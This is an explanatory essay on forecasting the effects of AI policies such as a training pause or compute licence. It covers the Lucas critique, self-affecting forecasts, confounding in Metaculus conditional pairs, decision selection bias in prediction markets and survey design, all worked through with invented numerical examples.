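# AI forecasts that depend on policy, and forecasts that change what they predict

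## The Lucas critique and forecasts that affect their own outcome

A policy-conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a government or company adopts, or does not adopt, a stated policy. For example, a forecaster might estimate how much a two-year government pause on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, would delay the arrival of AI that can do most human work. Such forecasts are hard because patterns in past data may no longer hold when policy changes, since people change their behaviour in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

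To answer the question about the pause, a forecaster might fit a curve to records of how much computing power went into past models and how well those models performed, then hold computing power flat for two years and read off the delay. But if the records all come from years without a pause, they describe companies that planned on there being none. During a pause, companies might use their idle chips for many small experiments, move abroad, or look harder for training methods that need less computing power. If they saw the pause coming, they might start their biggest training runs early. Any of these reactions would change the relation between computing power and ability that the curve describes.

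Asking experts does not avoid this problem, because their sense of how AI companies behave comes largely from the same years as the data. An expert's odds of powerful AI "if there is a pause" may also reflect both the effect of the pause and the conditions that led to it, such as a serious AI accident.

### Lucas's argument

When Lucas wrote, economists compared policies by running them through large statistical models of the economy. In slightly simplified symbols, the models had this form:

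next y = F(y, x, θ, ε)

The variable y is the current state of the economy, such as its output and prices. The outside influences on it, x, include policy settings such as tax rates, and ε (epsilon) stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ (theta) describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend, and the formula F combines all these. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they used a different x for each, kept θ the same and computed the results.

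Lucas objected to leaving θ alone. The numbers in θ record the results of decisions, and people make those decisions with some view of the future taxes, prices and incomes they will face. When the policy rule changes, a sensible view of the future changes too, and so do the decisions. Lucas therefore proposed a pair of equations:

x = G(y, λ, η)

next y = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

λ (lambda) stands for the numbers that define the policy rule, G for the way the rule turns the state of the economy into policy settings, and η (eta) for random departures from the rule. Writing θ(λ) marks the fact that behaviour depends on the rule. A change in λ works twice, through x and through θ, and the older method leaves out the change in θ. For a pause on training runs, λ would include the size of run at which the ban begins and how long the ban lasts. θ would include the way companies divide their money between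 large runs, small experiments and research on efficiency.

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Post-war data seemed to offer governments a trade: accept more inflation and get less unemployment. Economists call this pattern the Phillips curve. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong with it. Let

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. Inflation has been around 2% for years and people expect 2%, so unemployment averages 5%. The government now raises inflation to 4%. While people still expect 2%, unemployment falls to 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4%. Once they come to expect 4%, the bracket is zero again and unemployment returns to 5%. The country keeps the higher inflation and has nothing to show for it.

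A statistician with data from only the 2% years would have missed this. Expected inflation never changes in those years, so the data fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. At 4% inflation, that line gives 4% unemployment permanently, and more data from 2% years would only make the statistician more confident in that forecast. After people adjust, the line becomes unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The intercept, which is θ in this example, rose from 6 to 7 because the policy changed.

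In Lucas's fuller version, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, they cannot be sure whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising, so they raise output only somewhat. In a country where the general price level varies a lot, sellers attribute more of any rise to inflation and respond less. Policy therefore affects both the slope of the line and its starting number.

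The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' investment, implicitly assuming that firms take each change to be permanent. But a government that uses a tax credit to fight recessions intends it to be temporary, so that firms hurry to invest before it lapses. Lucas worked through a credit that firms know will be available for one year at a time, with gaps of about five years. Introducing the credit raised the stock of capital that firms want by roughly 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change assumption implied, although Lucas thought that a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the figure somewhat. Because people can respond at once to a policy they know is temporary, forecasters can't rely on the common hope that behaviour will change slowly enough for the old estimates to remain useful for a while.

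According to Johnson's *Expecting Robert Lucas* (2024), a history of Lucas's ideas and politics, Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were decent and improving, but objected to using the models to guide policy. He considered his critique "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies, however well a model had predicted in the past. The same distinction applies to AI forecasts. An excellent record of predicting next year's AI models while policy stays the same is weak evidence of how well the same methods would predict the effects of a pause.

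Lucas argued that people's reactions to a policy become predictable when they and the forecaster share a view of what the policy is. If a government makes a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern, people learn the pattern slowly and unevenly, and a forecaster has little evidence to use. If it announces a rule and people understand it, past experience with similar rules may help. By that standard, reactions to a law with a published size limit and end date would be easier to forecast than reactions to a string of emergency orders. Reactions to a first pause would still be hard to forecast. Lucas noted that the American investment tax credit of 1962 was so new that it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to infer what rule firms thought lay behind it.

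### Three problems that are easy to confuse

A forecast about an AI pause can go wrong because companies react to the pause. They might buy chips early or move their training runs. Strictly speaking, the term "Lucas critique" applies only to this kind of error.

It can also go wrong because adopting a pause is a sign of other things. Perhaps governments would pause AI only after a frightening jump in its abilities. Powerful AI might then arrive sooner, on average, in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one, even if every pause delayed it. The jump would be a confounder, something that makes both the policy and the outcome more likely, so that they occur together even if neither causes the other. Confounding doesn't require anyone's behaviour to change. It arises because governments choose policies for reasons, which is also a problem for Lucas's programme. The economist Herschel Grossman,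 in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work showing that the strategy Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policy is itself open to the logic of the Lucas critique. Grossman proposed separating forecasts from counterfactuals and modelling the government's policy as a choice.

People can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a respected group announces that a bill to pause AI development would delay powerful AI by only a month. Legislators may drop the bill, or rewrite it to close the loopholes that made the group's estimate so low. If they rewrite it, the delay would be longer than a month, and the announcement would have made the forecast wrong.

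Two thought experiments help to tell the problems apart. If the forecaster keeps the forecast secret, nobody else can react to it, but companies still react to the pause and the pause is still a sign of other things. If a coin toss decides whether the pause happens, its adoption no longer reveals anything about the world, but companies still react to the pause.

Reactions to a forecast are closely related to the Lucas critique, because in both cases people act on what they expect and so change what the forecaster was trying to predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, even places the question of whether such forecasts can be valid at the heart of Lucas's critique. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a forecast can change its own outcome when no policy has changed.

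### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A self-affecting forecast, called "performative" in the technical literature, is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it predicts. The chance can rise or fall, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example of each in *Performative Prediction*. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road, which makes it less likely to be empty.

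The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this effect ruled out economic forecasting. He reasoned that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their economic activity would change the result. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't change the weather. Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will go there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

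Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon dealt with elections, in which a published poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both replies rest on the difference between a private forecast, which nobody else sees, and a public one. A public forecast may change events and still be correct if the forecaster allows for the change in advance. The forecaster needs a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

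Let p be the published probability of an event and R(p) the true chance of the event once people have read the forecast. A fixed point is a value of p at which R(p) = p. At least one exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. The true chance cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. This holds even for a yes-or-no event such as the passing of a law, because the probability of the event can still vary smoothly with the forecast.

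To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecast of p is partly self-fulfilling and makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.4p. Setting p = 0.3 + 0.4p gives 0.6p = 0.3, so the fixed point is 0.5. If the forecast is instead partly self-defeating and makes the true chance 0.6 − 0.4p, then 1.4p = 0.6 and the fixed point is about 0.43. If a government prevents the event whenever p exceeds 0.5, and the event happens otherwise, then R drops from 1 to 0 as p passes 0.5. No forecast is correct in this case, because R never equals p.

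| Published forecast p | True chance if it becomes 0.3 + 0.4p | True chance if it becomes 0.6 − 0.4p | True chance if the government prevents the event when p exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0 |

The bottom row matters to anyone who judges forecasters by results. A forecast that gives an event a probability of 0.8 looks better than it should if people help bring the event about, and worse if they try to prevent it.

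Economists soon built on the 1954 result. In a panel discussion that Hoover and Young (2013) published as *Rational Expectations*, Lucas credited John Muth, a former colleague, with seeing that behaviour and expectations determine each other. Muth had argued in 1961 that if people's expectations already match, on average, what the relevant economic theory predicts, a public prediction will have no substantial effect. In the inflation example, expecting 4% when inflation is 4% is a fixed point in this sense, because announcing the figure would tell people nothing new.

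A correct public forecast may exist even if nobody can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the self-defeating example, if people reacted only half as strongly, the true chance would be 0.6 − 0.2p and the correct forecast would be 0.5 instead of 0.43. A forecaster can learn R from past misses when an event recurs, but a first AI pause happens only once.

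A correct public prediction is also less certain to exist in richer models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved. By contrast, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

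Perdomo proved that, even when R jumps, a forecaster who may pick forecasts partly at random can always make them match outcomes on average. In the example of the government that steps in above 0.5, the forecaster could toss a coin between publishing 0.50 and 0.51. Over many such events, about half would happen, as forecast. Yet each forecast would be close to one half, even though publishing it had made the event either certain or impossible. Perdomo likewise concludes that forecasts can pass demanding checks of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

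More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct, so whoever chose between them would in effect choose how likely the event was. Bank runs work this way because people withdraw their money when they expect others to.

Forecasters who are scored on accuracy can still have an incentive to influence the outcome. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that this can fail once forecasts influence events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and publishing a forecast moves that chance 40% of the way towards the published number. Let the penalty be the squared difference between the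 forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An honest forecast of 0.7 leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 1 raises the chance to 82% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.18.

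## Writing a policy-conditional question and reading the answer

A forecast about a policy is hard to learn from unless somebody can later mark it right or wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where people publish probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, the usual tool is a conditional pair, two linked questions about how likely an outcome is if some event happens and how likely it is if the event does not.

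Each conditional pair on Metaculus joins a "parent" question about the event to a "child" question about the outcome. In Metaculus's example, the parent is whether it will rain today and the child is whether it will rain tomorrow. Forecasters give one probability of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and another if it doesn't. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if no" branch and nobody gets a score for it. The "if yes" branch resolves the next day to the same answer as the child question, and Metaculus scores it like any other forecast. The parent must have a yes-or-no answer, but the child's answer can also be a number or a date.

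In one finished pair of conditional questions on Metaculus, 28 forecasters estimated the chance that a developer would pause training a language model because of a dangerous capability. They put it at 3% if a model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running) before 2025, and at 1% if none did. No model passed and no developer paused training for that reason, so the 1% forecast scored well. The 3% forecast could not be scored or checked because its condition was not met.

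Only one branch of any conditional pair can happen, so scoring can't test the gap between the two forecasts, which is what someone choosing a policy wants to know. An excellent record on conditional pairs shows that a forecaster is good at predicting outcomes in the circumstances that came about, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster's gaps were right.

### What the question has to fix

A usable question fixes the text of the policy, the date by which it must be in force, the threshold for the outcome and the period in which the outcome counts. For the pause on large training runs, the wording might be tightened like this:

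| Part of the question | Too loose | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The US pauses AI | A federal law forbids all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for at least 24 months |
| Date | Soon | The law takes effect before 1 January 2028 |
| Outcome threshold | An AI disaster | A single event, caused mainly by an AI system, does more than $1 billion of damage |
| Horizon | Eventually | The event begins between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032 |

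The period for counting outcomes starts when the policy deadline passes. Otherwise, a disaster in 2027 that frightened Congress into a pause would count as an outcome of the pause.

Loosely worded policy conditions cause the most trouble. Metaculus once asked whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by the start of 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the question's definitions didn't cover, so Metaculus could not resolve the question either way. A partial pause in AI development could easily cause the same problem. More recently, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos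 5 and Fable 5. That order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

A precisely worded condition can still cover too many different policies. In July 2026, 820 forecasters gave Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* a 21% chance of resolving yes. According to the terms reprinted on the prediction market Manifold, it resolves yes if a 2026 federal law or executive order places at least one new AI safety requirement on a private developer or deployer. Mandatory incident reports or limits on deployment would both qualify. Those terms work for forecasting whether Congress or the president will act. But if the question were used as the parent of a pair, the resulting forecast would average over very different policies, weighted by how likely each one is, and would mostly reflect the mildest rule that qualifies.

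### Policy pairs on AI in 2026

Twelve forecasters on Metaculus answered a pair of conditional questions about when AI systems would be capable of developing AI software. They estimated July 2028 if the US restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it did not. The US did not, so Metaculus annulled the first question. The second was still open in June 2026.

These forecasts are weak evidence that restrictions would have caused a 15-month delay, because only twelve people made them and they had little reason to work hard on the "if yes" branch. In Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), 80 forecasters answered the parent question on its own, and their forecast at one point stood at 0.1%. At that probability, a new forecast on the "if yes" branch had about one chance in a thousand of ever being scored. In another Metaculus pair, 15 forecasters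 expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, in May 2030 if three AI labs agreed to constrain their models' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. The labs made no such agreement, so this condition also went unmet.

A policy can also be the child, meaning the outcome being forecast. In July 2025, 52 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power before 2050 if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they did not. The overall chance of the limits is a weighted average of these two figures, so it must be between 15% and 30%. By June 2026, the unconditional question on Metaculus stood at 39.9%. If all three figures were from the same day, at least one would have to be wrong. But they are almost a year apart and come from different groups, so opinion may have changed.

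### Two gaps from a 2023 workshop

In 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Metaculus reported the median forecasts and warned readers not to treat them as fully authoritative.

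One question was about recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI agents that improve the software around their own language model. Participants gave this a 90% chance without restrictions on APIs, the channels through which programs call a model, and a 67% chance with them. Metaculus inferred that people worried about self-improving agents could have a high impact by making such restrictions more likely. This inference treats the 23-point gap as the effect of the policy, which is the difference that adopting it would make if circumstances before the decision were the same.

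A second question shows why this may be a mistake. The participants put the chance of US limits on the computing power used in training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if none did. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Here the event brings about the policy. The participants reasoned that a "warning shot" would win support for measures that politicians would otherwise not consider, and this idea came up throughout the workshop.

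If warning shots also make API restrictions more likely, governments would tend to adopt those restrictions in worlds where AI had already done something alarming and where agents may be closer to improving themselves. The 67% would then be too high as a forecast for restrictions adopted without such a scare, and the true effect could be larger than 23 points.

Other figures from the workshop point the opposite way. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and a 5% chance of coming together with export controls that would stop Americans from openly releasing powerful language models. Taken literally, five in every seven worlds with API restrictions also have the export controls. With both policies in place, the chance of self-improvement was 60%. If x is the chance with API restrictions alone, then

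5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × x = 67%

and x is about 85%. On these numbers, API restrictions by themselves go with a drop of only about five points from 90%. The medians of a handful of people need not fit together this neatly, so the 85% is only a rough guide. Still, much of the 23-point gap could belong to a second policy that tends to arrive with the first.

### A pause that looks dangerous

The forecasting company FutureSearch found a starker case in 2026. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the author asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. Its forecast was 62% if the US legislated a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if not. A policymaker who read this gap as the effect of a pause would conclude that a pause makes such an event about eight times as likely.

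The explanation in the model's written reasoning was different. The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, because Congress and the president were both hostile to one. A pause would pass only after a shock to the political system, so the worlds with a pause were "overwhelmingly" ones where such a shock had occurred. Such a shock also makes a billion-dollar disaster likely. FutureSearch considered this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question. Its remedy is to ask the model for an effect, but it intends this for decisions such as grants and did not apply it to the pause.

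Invented numbers can reproduce the pattern. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance. A pause follows 60% of shocks and happens 0.3% of the time without one. After a shock, the risk of disaster is 75% with a pause and 80% without. If there is no shock, it is 5% with a pause and 7% without. In this model a pause always helps. Out of 100,000 possible worlds:

| Circumstances | Worlds | Worlds with a disaster |
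|---|---|---|
| Shock, then a pause | 1,200 | 900 |
| Shock, no pause | 800 | 640 |
| No shock, but a pause | 294 | 15 |
| No shock, no pause | 97,706 | 6,839 |

A pause occurs in 1,494 of these worlds, and a disaster follows in 915 of those 1,494, so the "if yes" branch is 61%. In the "if no" branch, a disaster occurs in 7,479 of the 98,506 worlds without a pause, or about 8%. The gap is large because the shock is a confounder, present in four in five of the worlds with a pause and fewer than one in a hundred of the others.

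The effect of a pause is the difference in risk between imposing it in every world, whether or not there was a shock, and imposing it in none. With a pause in every world, disasters occur in 75% of the 2,000 worlds with a shock and 5% of the other 98,000, for a total of 6,400, or 6.4%. With no pause in any world, the rates are 80% and 7%, for a total of 8,460, or 8.5%. Imposing the pause therefore lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

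A reader could not have learned this from the pair of forecasts alone. If two of the numbers were changed, so that the risk was 70% after a shock without a pause and 8% in calm times with one, the forecasts would be 62% and 8%, almost the same as before. But imposing a pause would then raise the risk, from 8.3% to 9.3%. Since nearly the same pair of forecasts is possible whether a pause lowers or raises the risk, a reader also needs the forecasters' reasoning.

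### Forecasts conditional on the pace of AI

Some surveys use the speed of AI progress as the condition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, did this in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

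| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are useful background for a policy forecast, but no government can directly choose the slow scenario. Suppose a policy made the slow scenario 20 percentage points more likely and the rapid one 20 points less likely. Multiplying that shift by the eight-point difference in risk between the scenarios suggests the policy would take 1.6 points off the risk by 2100. This assumes that progress slowed by law is as safe as progress that is slow because the research is hard. But companies might stockpile chips and ideas during a pause and advance quickly once it ended, the kind of reaction the Lucas critique describes.

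The forecasts also assume some policy. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before a catastrophe could grow so large, so their numbers for rapid progress already include the benefit of those mandates. An analyst who took the 10% as the risk with no new rules and then subtracted the benefit of a new safety law would count part of that benefit twice.

### Decision selection bias and the coin market

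An experiment has shown that prediction markets have a version of the same problem. In a conditional prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an outcome happens, but the market refunds every bet if the stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using the prices in these markets to make decisions, an idea he called futarchy. A government could run one market on the results of adopting a law and another on the results of rejecting it, then choose the option with the better price.

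The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that these prices do not measure effects, and offered a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market. Coin A is the slightly better choice because it is more likely to land heads.

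Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, except that the organiser revealed coin B's true nature 24 hours before the close. Before the reveal, coin B traded far above coin A.

The traders had good reason to pay so much. Suppose someone buys coin B at price U. There is a 59% chance that the reveal shows a coin that always lands heads. Its price then jumps, the organiser flips it, and the contract pays $1. There is a 41% chance that it always lands tails, in which case its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and the buyer gets U back. The contract is therefore worth

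0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × U

which is more than U whenever U is below $1. Buyers who trust the procedure completely should bid the price all the way up to $1.

They will stop short of $1 if they allow for some error. Let α be the chance that the organiser ends up flipping the wrong coin after the reveal. The bet on coin B then stands with probability 0.59(1 − α) when the coin is all heads and 0.41α when it is all tails, so

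U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

For example, if α were 14%, U would be about $0.90. The price estimates the chance of heads in the cases where coin B is flipped, and the reveal has removed most of the bad cases.

This is decision selection bias, the distortion of a conditional price when information that arrives after the price is set can still influence the decision. The pause example has the same structure, because the shock could arrive after a forecaster writes down 62% but before Congress votes.

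In Bailey's market, the price was right by the close because the coin was revealed before trading ended. Dynomight replied with a version in which the distortion can last to the end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number does nothing. Until a 1 or a 2 comes up, the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, the organiser flips the unrevealed coin B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If the reveal comes first, the bet stands only if the coin is all heads. Coin B is therefore worth 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about $0.74, until the market closes or the coin is revealed. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being all heads would trade at $0.62 and beat the 60% coin.

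Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts doesn't help. Two traders can agree about everything that will happen if their bets stand, but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where the market refunds them. Every payout rule that refunds cancelled bets gives both traders the same expected return, so they will pay the same price even though they disagree about how good the option is. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh with suspicion.

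In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that both coin markets give biased prices but thought the problem avoidable. The bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. Hanson proposed that the decision-maker announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders need not worry about later news. He would also let people with inside knowledge trade, so that the price reflects what the decision-maker knows. If nobody can say when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible moment. A bet on flipping coin B now would then be worth $0.59, because nothing can be revealed between the bet and the flip.

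For the pause, the remedy would be to open the markets just before a scheduled vote in Congress, when everyone would know whether a shock had occurred. In the invented model, traders would compare 75% with 80% after a shock, or 5% with 7% in calm times, and in both cases see that the pause helps. But if the parent question of a Metaculus pair stays open for a year, a shock could occur at any time during that year. Inside knowledge is harder to deal with, because legislators and their staff would have to be free to bet on bills they can pass or block.

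Deciding some cases at random also solves the problem, as Hanson notes. If a lottery decides whether to adopt a pause, the two branches in the invented model give 6.4% and 8.5%, and the difference between them is the true effect. The decision-maker could let a lottery settle only one decision in a hundred and refund all bets on the other 99. But traders would then tie up their money in bets that rarely count, and the decision-maker would have to obey the lottery even when it picked the option that everyone thought worse. A foundation that awards hundreds of small grants might accept these drawbacks. A legislature is unlikely to decide a national pause on AI by lottery, and a first pause would be a single decision rather than one of hundreds.

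## Estimating a policy's effect when companies and governments react

The effect of a policy includes the ways companies and other governments respond to it. Estimating it takes five steps:

1. Ask what difference the policy would make, and tell whoever answers not to treat its adoption as a clue about the state of the world.
2. Say who decides, when the policy starts and how likely it is to last.
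3. List the companies, officials and foreign governments with a reason to react, and what each would probably do.
4. Forecast the outcome after those reactions.
5. Say how far the policy lies outside past experience, and widen the range of answers accordingly.

Donors need the first step as much as policymakers do. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee points out that a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, since the donor would not have funded one that looked hopeless.

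### What economists said about six AI policies

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of US economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) if the country adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and if it adopted exactly one. On their own, these would be ordinary conditional questions, but the researchers also told respondents to judge each policy in isolation and to ignore the conditions, political or otherwise, under which the US might adopt it.

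The median answers for 2030 were:

| Policy | Effect on annual GDP growth (points) | Effect on participation (points) | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 | +0.5 | 10% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2.0 | 0.4% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | +0.3 | 0 | 15% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 6.6% |
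| Job guarantee | 0 | +1.0 | 0.8% |

The instruction matters most for basic income. If the US introduced it within months, the country would probably be in a crisis, perhaps mass unemployment, and some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make basic income inevitable. A forecaster who treated its adoption as evidence of such conditions would expect low participation even if the payments themselves kept nobody out of work. The economists were told to ignore that evidence and still forecast a two-point drop, or about five million people. Most of their written reasons concerned people choosing not to work. They also forecast a two-point drop from the policy when told to assume rapid AI progress both with and without it, so the forecast probably doesn't come from assuming that basic income and rapid AI progress would arrive together.

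If respondents follow the instruction, it removes confounding, but it doesn't specify what reactions they should assume. The proposed tax would charge organisations $50 per megawatt-hour for AI-related electricity above 100,000 megawatt-hours a year. One economist thought companies might delay their data centres, shrink them or move them abroad. Others thought firms would find cheap ways to avoid the tax, or that it was too small to matter. A median of zero does not show which of these responses forecasters expected, and someone considering a tax three times as high would need to know. Tripling the tax might change little if companies can avoid it cheaply, but companies already close to moving abroad might leave. Respondents could first forecast the reaction, for instance the share of affected computing that would leave the country, and then the effect on growth.

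One economist expected the AI programme to raise growth by making rapid AI progress more likely. A forecast that assumes rapid progress with or without the programme leaves out that benefit. The median effect on growth was smaller under that assumption, at 0.2 points instead of 0.3, but a gap this small is weak evidence. Karger and colleagues sensibly asked separately how the programme would change the odds of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

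### Four conditions, and whether legislation meets them

FutureSearch, the company behind the example of the dangerous-looking pause, sells a tool that forecasts the effects of decisions. It considers these forecasts reliable when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. If a committee decides, the forecaster starts to wonder what would win over its members. If the decision is a year away, the forecaster has to imagine how the world will change before then. If the decision is easy to reverse, "no" today may become "yes" next month, which makes it harder to compare the effects of the two. Each of these problems makes the forecaster more likely to go back to treating the decision as a clue to the circumstances behind it.

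FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker, and adds that "others may adapt to the decision, partially offsetting it or amplifying its effects". This instruction covers what Karger and colleagues left to each respondent, but the AI must still work out who will adapt and how much. Users can write their own assumptions, but these replace all the defaults, according to the tool's documentation, *Decision*. A user who specified only that a grant would be public would therefore also delete the instruction to count other people's reactions.

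AI legislation fails at least three of the conditions. Hundreds of members of Congress vote on a federal law, the president can veto it, and an agency may write the details. The process can take years, and a later Congress can repeal the law. A bill's sponsor can provide some of the needed background, such as the bill's text, but not the companies' private training plans. An executive order comes closer to meeting the conditions because the president can sign it alone and without delay, but the next president can revoke it.

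A company's response also depends on how long it expects a rule to last, as with Lucas's temporary tax credit. A company that expects repeal within a year may postpone a large training run, while one that expects the rule to stay may move the run abroad.

A forecasting question about legislation can come closer to meeting the four conditions if it is set at the last moment of choice, such as when Congress has passed a bill and the president must sign or veto it within the week. The forecaster should then describe the circumstances in which the bill passed, because its effect may depend on them. In the previous section's invented model, a pause cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points after a shock but only two in calm times.

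FutureSearch is describing its own product, and it offers little evidence that the method works. Its judgment that the tool matches a great human adviser is based on the reasoning it has observed. It also cites its forecaster's track record, but that is weak evidence that the forecaster estimates effects well, as it is for conditional pairs.

### A licence that companies can avoid

Suppose a government requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny of AI models. In this invented example, companies would carry out 20 such runs a year if no licence were required, and reviewers block a quarter of the runs they see. A forecaster who ignores reactions to the rule subtracts five and predicts 15 powerful models a year.

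But companies face fewer duties below the threshold, so some will try to get under it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports several ways to do so and still reach leading capability, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of older models, or spending more computing power when the model answers questions. Suppose companies redesign ten runs to fall just below the threshold, with similar capability. The reviewers now see only ten runs and block 2.5 of them on average. That leaves 7.5 licensed runs and ten redesigned ones, or 17.5 in all, so the licence prevents half as many as the simple forecast implied. If companies redesign r runs, the number left is

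20 − 0.25 × (20 − r)

which rises from 15 when nobody redesigns anything to 20 when everybody does.

Companies that hear about the rule a year ahead can also train early. Suppose they do this with four of the ten runs that they can't easily shrink. In the first year of the rule, the reviewers then see six runs and block 1.5 of them.

| Assumption | Powerful models in the year before the rule | In its first year | Two-year total |
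|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Licence, no reactions | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Ten runs redesigned | 20 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| Ten redesigned, four brought forward | 24 | 14.5 | 38.5 |

In the bottom row, the licence stopped only 1.5 runs out of 40, but the simple forecast would look successful to anyone who checked only the first year, when the count was 14.5 against a forecast of 15. An estimate of the effect should therefore start counting when the government announces the rule. The warning against an early start in conditional pairs does not apply here, because the futures with and without the licence share the same history up to the announcement.

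The forecaster must also compare the result with what would have happened in the same years without a licence, not with earlier years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Some of the ten runs might therefore have dropped below the threshold anyway, and the forecaster shouldn't count those as reactions to the licence.

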